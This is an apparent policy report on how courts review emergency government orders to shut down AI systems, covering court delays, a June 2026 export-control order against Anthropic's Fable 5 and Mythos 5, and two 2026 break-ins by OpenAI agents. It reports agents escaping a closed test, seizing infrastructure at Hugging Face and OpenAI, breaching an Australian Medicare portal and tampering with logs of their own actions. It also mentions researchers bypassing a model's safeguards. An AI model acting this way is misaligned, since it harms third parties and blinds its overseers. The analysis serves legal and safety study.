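# Court Review of Emergency AI Shutdown Orders When Harm Unfolds in Hours

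## What emergency AI orders are and how courts review them

An emergency order is a binding government instruction to stop, slow or restrict an AI system at once, before ordinary procedure is complete. Ordinarily, an agency would give the company notice, hear its answer and publish reasons, and the company could sue before it had lost much. That process is too slow when harm unfolds in hours. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with its own access to programs, passwords and accounts, can empty an investment portfolio or erase a company's files in an afternoon. An official can respond the same day by letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used a letter to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), and that the company received it at 5:21 on a Friday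 afternoon in June 2026.

Courts are much slower. In the year to June 2026, the median civil case in the federal trial courts took 6.9 months from filing to disposition, and the median case that went to trial took 33.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). The overall median is volatile. It was 22.5 months the year before, probably because the courts closed a large stock of old cases then. In the District of Columbia, where many suits against federal agencies begin, the two medians were 7.1 and 66.4 months. Appeals that go straight from an agency to an appeals court are no quicker. Those decided on the merits took a median of 13.7 months in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025). These figures are for ordinary cases. A judge can act on an urgent request within a day, but that initial decision seldom settles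 whether the order was lawful.

### From one account to the power supply

The mildest order suspends an account. The company that runs the model blocks one customer, or everyone who shows a certain pattern of use, and other customers notice nothing. This works well when a person is misusing a commercial service, but badly against an agent that holds logins no human knows about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in revoking an agent's credentials.

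A stronger order slows the model. The company reduces the model's response speed or computing power so that all customers keep some service, though of poorer quality, while the official finds out more. A similar order disables a single capability, such as running code, and leaves the rest alone.

An order can also bar a class of users, such as those in a particular country or trade. Whether it stays that narrow depends on whether the company can tell its users apart. In June, Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone's access to the models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

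Withdrawing a model cuts off all users, including any hospital or utility that has built the model into its work. That is presumably why the graded list of measures in the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill not yet enacted, includes moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. Withdrawal also does not stop copies that run on other people's machines, because the developer cannot switch them off.

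The last step is to cut off the computing or the electricity. A willing operator in the right building can do this easily, but an official outside must first find the building and then compel its owner. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats shutdown as fairly straightforward so long as the AI system is confined to data centres. Colgan and colleagues are much more pessimistic, concluding that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They note that in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid, and that a court order could overcome an unwilling operator but "would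 take time".

The ranking is rough, because each step comes in narrow and broad versions. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that an official can have a single chip or a whole data centre disconnected. Cutting power to one rack of machines may hurt far fewer people than withdrawing a popular model. Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to ask which measure would halt the incident with the least disruption, and a company challenging an order is likely to put the same question to a judge.

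### Four periods

Talk of "speed" in this field runs together four stretches of time, each with its own causes of delay:

1. Detection time runs from the start of the harm until someone notices it.
2. Decision time runs from detection until an official issues the order.
3. The wait for a judge runs from the order to the first judicial look at it.
4. The wait for a ruling runs from that first look to the final decision.

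Detection time can be the longest of the four in an emergency, and an AI system may lengthen it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations while it feeds falsified logs to the firm that deployed it. Improving the courts would not reduce the time it takes to detect such an agent.

The time needed to decide on an emergency order includes the time needed to find out which system is causing the harm and who controls it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing internally found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, by Perez's account. Had the attack still been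 running, even an official with full legal power and a sympathetic judge would not have known during those days whom to order to do what. Aviation regulators had an easier task in March 2019, because everyone knew which aircraft had crashed and who flew the others. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, the European regulator on the 12th and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the 13th, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause.

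Getting before a judge can take far less time than getting a final ruling, so a single figure for "court time" means little. An early order and the final ruling can also go opposite ways. When the networking site LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a firm that collected data from its pages, hiQ quickly won a temporary order against the block, and an appeals court upheld that order twice. More than five years after the dispute began, the trial court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on collecting the data, and the parties agreed to a permanent order against hiQ. That dispute was private and not an emergency, but a company contesting a government shutdown would seek the same sort of temporary protection, with the same risk that the final ruling goes the other way.

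### What a court can do, and when

In prior review, a judge examines an order before it takes effect. US workplace-safety law requires this even for imminent danger. An inspector who finds one can warn the employer and the workers, but the Secretary of Labor must ask a federal court to restrain it. In later review, a judge examines an order that has already taken effect. The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX was "effective immediately", so an airline could have challenged it in court only after its aircraft were grounded. Perez finds that later review is usual for agency stop orders, in fields from rail to export control.

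The timing of court review determines who bears the risk while a judge considers a shutdown order. If review must come before the shutdown, the AI system keeps running in the meantime and may harm the public if it is dangerous. An order reviewed afterward takes the system offline first, so the company and its customers bear the loss if it was safe.

Interim relief is a temporary court decision that suspends or limits an order until the case is decided. For example, a judge might let hospitals keep using a withdrawn model while its developer argues that the withdrawal was unlawful. One form of interim relief is a stay, which suspends an order during a challenge. Filing a challenge does not necessarily stay the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, a company could petition the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order but would have to keep obeying it in the meantime.

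US courts have two further instruments for acting before a case is over. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that a judge may issue before hearing the other side. If issued that way, it expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. In 2011 the US government sought one in Connecticut against the unnamed operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. A preliminary injunction comes after both sides have had a chance to argue and normally lasts until the final judgment. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the halt with a preliminary injunction in *Hornbeck*. As these examples suggest, governments and AI companies can seek either order against each other.

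The Supreme Court's test for a preliminary injunction, from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), requires the applicant to show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest are on its side. The Court held that a "possibility" of irreparable harm is not enough. For a challenger to an AI shutdown, the public interest is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet, since the government will argue that switching the system back on endangers people who aren't parties to the case.

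How closely a judge examines an order depends on deference, which is how far a court relies on an official's judgement instead of forming its own. A deferential judge reading an agency's account of a model's test results asks whether the agency could reasonably have seen danger in them, not whether the danger was real. The *Hornbeck* judge gave the Interior Department little deference and faulted it for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

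*Hornbeck* also shows that an agency that can reissue an order faster than a court can review it may lose in court and still keep the activity stopped. The department withdrew its moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The appeals court then dismissed the appeal over the first moratorium as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained. When the district judge held the department in contempt for issuing the replacement, the appeals court reversed because the injunction covered only the first moratorium.

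### Two kinds of error

An official facing a possible AI emergency can err by stopping a safe system or by failing to stop a dangerous one. The damage from a wrongful stop may outlast the order. After the drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico, rigs left, deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill that prompted the moratorium would have hurt the industry anyway. Failing to stop a dangerous system allows whatever harm it goes on to cause. As Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall, the official will often have to decide before all the information is in.

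Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. Agency orders accounted for 58 of the 241 stops and court orders for 41. Two language models did the first round of coding and Perez settled the contested cases, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A larger problem is that the incidents come from a public database of harms and near-harms. A harmless system that an official shut down for no good reason would not normally be included, so the data offer some evidence about failures to stop a system but almost none about wrongful stops.

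Faster courts would not take care of both errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent does harm for 30 hours before anyone notices, an official takes 6 hours to decide on an order, and a judge takes 12 to approve it. The harm lasts 48 hours. It would last 38 if the judge took only 2 hours, and 36 if no judge were needed. Most of the harm happens before anyone detects it, when the court is not yet involved. Perez makes the same point about orders used against hijacked computer networks, where someone must first detect the threat and work out how to interrupt it, however quick the judge is.

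If the alarm was false and the order took effect without a judge, the court's speed determines how long customers go without a safe system, but not whether the mistake happens. The outage might last half a day if the court stays the order at its first review, or perhaps a year if customers must wait for the final ruling. Other things equal, a faster official makes the mistake more likely because there is less time to find an innocent explanation. Earlier detection also makes it more likely if it comes from a more sensitive alarm, which will go off more often for nothing. Only better evidence, arriving sooner, reduces both mistaken shutdowns and delays in stopping real harm.

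This problem is older in other fields. Administrative law supplies the rules for summary action, which is official action taken before the affected party has been heard, and for the hearing that must promptly follow. Public-health orders show how judges review restrictions that last for months as the facts change, and why it matters whether an order has an expiry date, on which it lapses unless the government renews it. Stock-market trading halts show how an authority can set the trigger, the fact or threshold required before it may use an emergency power, long before prices collapse.

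## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was the first US government order to pull a frontier model from the market. The order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline and ended before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

- 9 June: Anthropic released both models, which share one underlying system. As the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.
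- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*.
- 12 June: The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, by the company's account in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had withdrawn both models worldwide.
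- 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose software for lawyers runs on Anthropic's models, sued the federal government in Washington.
- 26 June: The department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline.
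- 30 June: The department withdrew the order, 18 days after issuing it. Anthropic restored access the next day, and Legion then dropped its suit.

### The telephone call and the letter

Some accounts of 12 June include a 90-minute deadline. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the export controls.

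The published wording of the letter has no such deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic must apply for a licence before exporting the models or releasing them to any foreign person, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but gave no expiry date. If the call came at 1 p.m., the 90 minutes ran out almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic took the models down only after it received the letter.

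The deadline was therefore probably an informal demand. The caller reportedly demanded that Anthropic remove the models, whereas the regulation Lutnick relied on empowers officials to require a licence. An oral order would have been possible, because the regulation lets officials give notice orally if they follow it up in writing within two working days. In its statement, Anthropic used the word "verbal" to refer to the evidence, not the deadline, complaining that officials had described the bypass to it only orally.

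The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though on either account it was less than a day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had seen no sign before the ultimatum that the government considered the model's export a security threat.

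### How a licence requirement became a shutdown

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, not an order to switch anything off. In such a letter, the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one nearly this broad.

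The letter covered sending the models abroad and releasing them to any "foreign person", meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. It reached foreign persons inside the United States mainly through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Giving a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to the models, for example, would count as an export to Canada. Any unlicensed release risked a penalty, and Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

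One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. He wrote that officials feared this, according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The provision fits the order badly because the letter restricted users in every country and cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could reply that a hostile intelligence service can open an account from anywhere.

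The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by informing a person that a licence is required. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. But the power applies to technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

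### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Fable 5 users send prompts to a server and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case for export control. However, a licence requirement limited to the weights would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees.

Harvard Law Review makes the most detailed case that remote use falls outside the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access alone is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service the regulations do not cover. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote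 access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law was insufficient. This argument is weaker because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, bases the government's argument on the purpose of the law. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as a frontier model. The department could also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If access lets a rival rebuild much of the model, perhaps access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code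 from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead focus on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers might contain such information, for instance about tools for cyberattacks. Users plainly receive the answers, so release would not be in doubt. But he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, which restricted the two models by name and did not identify any class of dangerous answers.

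By these arguments, the department had good authority over the weights but doubtful authority over ordinary use, and almost all of the order's effect was on ordinary use. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards were supposed to block, but they disagree about how much that mattered.

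The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, because the department published no technical findings. Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials about the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

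Anthropic replied on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. On 30 June it added that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model it tested, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block a wide range of probably harmless work, and that the bypass gave access only to work in that range. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

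Anthropic's comparison is specific enough for outsiders to check, and the government has published nothing to rebut it. But the comparison covers only what the researchers had extracted so far. Fable runs on the same underlying system as Mythos, and Anthropic had described models of that class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards. An official who learned of one gap in those safeguards could reasonably worry about others. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though nobody had yet.

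The company eventually trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The filter made it easier for the government to lift the order, but it does not establish whether the original danger justified one.

### What a judge could have examined

People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act. It requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules, and it lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or that the evidence does not support. The Export Control Reform Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts the department's export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review.

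This exemption would have deprived Anthropic of its best argument, which is that restricting Fable alone looks irrational if weaker models on open sale could do everything the Amazon researchers got Fable to do. Ordinary review tests for irrationality, but under the exemption a judge would not normally reach that question.

Constitutional claims remain available because section 4821 does not mention them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress had made that intention clear. A challenger could have argued that the department violated due process by acting without notice or a hearing. A challenger could also have made a free-speech claim, since some courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, although banning the use of a commercial service is quite different from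 banning the publication of code.

A challenger can still claim that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard such a claim even though an earlier export statute made the department's decision final. The court held that a department official had exceeded his authority by reversing a hearing judge's ruling, because the statute allowed him only to affirm, modify or vacate it. Legion likewise argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

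Such claims are hard to win. The Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). When a Chinese textile company challenged export restrictions in *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit required it to show that the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and found that it probably could not.

The strict test could have changed the outcome of the dispute over remote use. Under ordinary review, a judge would decide independently what "release" means, as the Supreme Court required in *Loper Bright* (2024), and the department could well have lost. But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act. Without that statute, the department would have needed only a reading that Congress had not plainly ruled out, so the order could have survived even if that reading was wrong.

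Legion might have done better by challenging the process. The Export Control Reform Act itself requires emerging technologies to be identified with public comment, so section 4821 does not remove that requirement. But the department could still have relied on the military-intelligence regulation, which has no such requirement.

### Why no court ruled, and whether one still could have

Legion was well placed to sue because its software team included Canadians working in Canada, whom the letter itself covered. Many American customers lost the models only because Anthropic chose to cut off everyone, so the government could have argued that their dispute was with Anthropic. Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).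 The company also planned to seek a preliminary injunction.

The department withdrew the order on the seventh day after Legion sued, though the government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint in federal court. The order lasted 18 days, less than a tenth of the time a median federal civil case takes. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question was still open when Legion dropped the suit.

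If Legion had continued the case, the government would have argued that it was moot, since no order remained after 30 June for a judge to suspend or set aside. The main exception to mootness covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The Supreme Court introduced it in *Southern Pacific Terminal v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1911), when a two-year agency order expired before the Court could rule. The exception applies only if the challenged action is too short for the courts to finish reviewing it and there is a reasonable expectation that the same party will face the same action again.

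An 18-day order easily meets the shortness requirement. In *Kingdomware v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated even two years as too short for full review. The repetition requirement is less certain to be met. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That helps a challenger, but the government would have argued that a new order would concern new facts, probably a different bypass and perhaps a different model.

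Legion could have answered this objection by focusing on the department's legal powers. In *Del Monte v. United States* (2009), the D.C. Circuit asked whether the same legal wrong was likely to recur, even if the facts would differ. Whether remote use counts as an export doesn't depend on which bypass worried officials. Legion would still have had to show that the next order was likely to cover a model it used. It had a reasonable argument, because its platform was built on Fable and it had developers in Canada, but Anthropic's was more direct.

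A related rule might have helped Legion more. A defendant who voluntarily stops the challenged conduct can have the case dismissed as moot only by showing that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume. The Supreme Court applied this rule to a national-security measure in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had removed a man from the No Fly List and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough. Lutnick gave no comparable assurance, so Legion would have had a fair chance of avoiding dismissal for mootness, though winning under the strict test would have been much harder.

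Anthropic, the most likely target of another such order, never sued over this one. The exception to mootness can preserve only a suit filed while the dispute was live, so to sue from July onward, the company would have had to show that a new order was imminent.

Anthropic had reasons to negotiate. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and its best models were offline for as long as the dispute lasted. It promised to give officials early access to future frontier models and their safeguards, and to report significant bypasses quickly. The department obtained these commitments through an order it never had to defend in court. In the letter withdrawing the order, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

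## Deciding whether there is time to ask a judge first

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 a day after Amazon's warning, without asking a judge first. Whether an official has time to ask depends on how much harm the wait would add. Court delays matter most when officials learn of a danger at once and know who controls the system. Officials had neither advantage in two other 2026 incidents, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and into an Australian government website. Most of the delay in those cases came before anyone could have asked a judge for an order.

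### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that should have been closed. They first wrote a file to an outside platform on 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI had a chance to notice in early July, when an internal server the agents were misusing broke down. At 19:50 UTC on 5 July, staff restoring it found unusual activity and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt server running within six hours, but by 8 July the agents were using it to reach the internet again.

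At 04:38 on 11 July the agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production machines. Later that day they began running their own commands on it, and within 13 hours they had administrative access to several groups of machines. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The break-in lasted about 58 hours.

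Hugging Face's detection date is less clear. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, puts detection "earlier this week", which probably means Monday the 13th. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to Saturday the 11th. Both dates could be right if software raised alarms on Saturday and staff understood them on Monday. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time.

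Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack but could not say whose agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm about agents attacking its internal systems went off at 12:03 on 19 July. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when the companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. That was four days after Hugging Face's public notice and seven days after the attack ended. OpenAI took responsibility publicly on 21 July.

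Expelling the agents from Hugging Face did not shut them down. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, and the company began stopping the test runs only at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. It reported that it had shut down the main family of models by 23 July, then found and stopped one more version on 29 July. A government order would probably not have made this much faster, because OpenAI already wanted to stop the models and still had to find them all.

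### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June (18 June in UTC, the date some accounts give). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

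OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs, but the company did not tell the Australian government for another 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish investigating first and later conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. It went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they found it at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September. After a weekend, the agency confirmed the weakness in its portal on 15 September and told Australia's signals-intelligence agency the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.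 The public had learned of it by 24 September, when *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement.

| | Hugging Face (UTC) | Medicare portal (Australian Eastern time) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 June, about 04:00 to 05:00 |
| Victim learns of it | Between 11 and 13 July | 11 September, 14:12 |
| OpenAI identifies its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
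| Containment | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July, 17:37, at OpenAI | Services Australia securing the portal by 14 September |
| First report to a government | By 16 July, from Hugging Face, with the source unknown | 10 September, 02:42, from OpenAI |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September |

### How much delay a court would have added

Suppose an official in each case had asked for an order as soon as the facts were reasonably firm, and a judge had taken 72 hours to approve it. In the Medicare case, 88 days passed before Services Australia confirmed the weakness, so the judge's review would have made up about 3 percent of the total time before approval. In the Hugging Face case, nine days passed between the break-in and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so the review would have made up about 25 percent. A six-hour review in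 that case would have made up less than 3 percent.

Late knowledge is therefore the main cause of delay when discovering a harm and tracing its source takes longer than a judge needs to decide. In the Medicare case, the news took nine days just to reach the Prime Minister's office, three times as long as a 72-hour review.

With the Fable order, by contrast, officials knew immediately which company to call, so 72 hours of review would have been by far the longest stage of the process.

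People may also usually discover problems sooner than these two break-ins suggest. Both involved one company's internal tests, which outsiders cannot watch, whereas customers may be the first to notice when a public product misbehaves.

OpenAI's early warnings could have left time for a judge. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, nearly 129 hours before the first theft of data from Hugging Face's production systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But on 5 July the evidence was odd activity on an internal server. An official with only that evidence would have had a weak case for any shutdown,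 and a judge would have had good reason to refuse.

### What the reporting deadlines would have changed

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, and all the deadlines below run from what the developer knows. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A proposal from November 2026 would allow 48 hours. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), from the same month, recommends wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours after a developer learns of an incident or has reasonable grounds to believe one has occurred. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI,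 which companies sign voluntarily, allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The table applies these limits to both incidents as if every rule had been in force and had covered them. The clock starts on 12 August for Medicare and, generously, with the security incident of 5 July for Hugging Face.

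| Time allowed | Medicare: report due | Days before the actual email | Hugging Face: report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (SB 53, imminent danger) | 13 August | 28 | 6 July |
| 48 hours (November 2026 proposal) | 14 August | 27 | 7 July |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act) | 15 August | 26 | 8 July |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 | 10 July |
| 15 days (SB 53, ordinary) | 27 August | 14 | 20 July |

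In the Medicare case, any of these deadlines would have saved at least two weeks, and the difference between 24 and 72 hours would hardly have mattered. But none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. In the Hugging Face case, the effect depends on when the deadline starts running. If it starts on 5 July, every deadline except the 15-day one would have led to a report before the theft on 11 July. If it starts on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its agents had done, the deadlines would have changed almost nothing, because the company disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

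The real rules are narrower than the table assumes. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California said that the Hugging Face attack fell below this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state was probably right, but it could have read the law differently, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the agents' messages, told Forlini that the agents had worked to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

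OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The federal AI Kill Switch Act would leave a similar gap because, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events outside "structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested.

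A report can also go to the wrong government. Ordinary reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and reports under the EU code go to European authorities. Services Australia would not have learned of the flaw in its portal from either kind of report.

### A rule for choosing

Once an official knows of a threat and who controls the system, the remaining choice is whether to ask a judge before or after the order takes effect. Six quantities decide it:

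- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- H is the harm per hour if it is real and the system keeps running.
- R is the number of hours that prior review takes.
- s is the chance that a judge stops a mistaken order.
- C is the cost per hour of a mistaken shutdown.
- T is the number of hours that a mistaken order would otherwise last.

If the threat is real, asking first lets the harm continue for R hours, at a cost of H × R. The official does not know whether it is real, so the expected cost of waiting is p × H × R. If the order is a mistake, which has a chance of 1 − p, a judge may stop it before it does any damage. The expected saving is (1 − p) × s × C × T. Prior review pays when

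(1 − p) × s × C × T > p × H × R.

Judge Richard Posner used a comparison of this kind for preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). He multiplied the harm of wrongly refusing the injunction by the chance that refusal would be wrong, did the same for granting it, and compared the two results.

Some invented figures show how the rule works: a 30 percent chance that the threat is real, harm of $5 million an hour if it is, a 50 percent chance that a judge stops a mistaken shutdown, and a cost of $2 million for each hour a mistaken shutdown lasts. The expected cost of a six-hour review is 0.3 × $5 million × 6 = $9 million. For a 72-hour review, it is $108 million. If a mistaken order would last 432 hours (18 days), as long as the Commerce Department's order did, prior review saves an expected 0.7 × 0.5 × $2 million × 432, or about $302 million. If it would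 last only 48 hours, the expected saving is $33.6 million.
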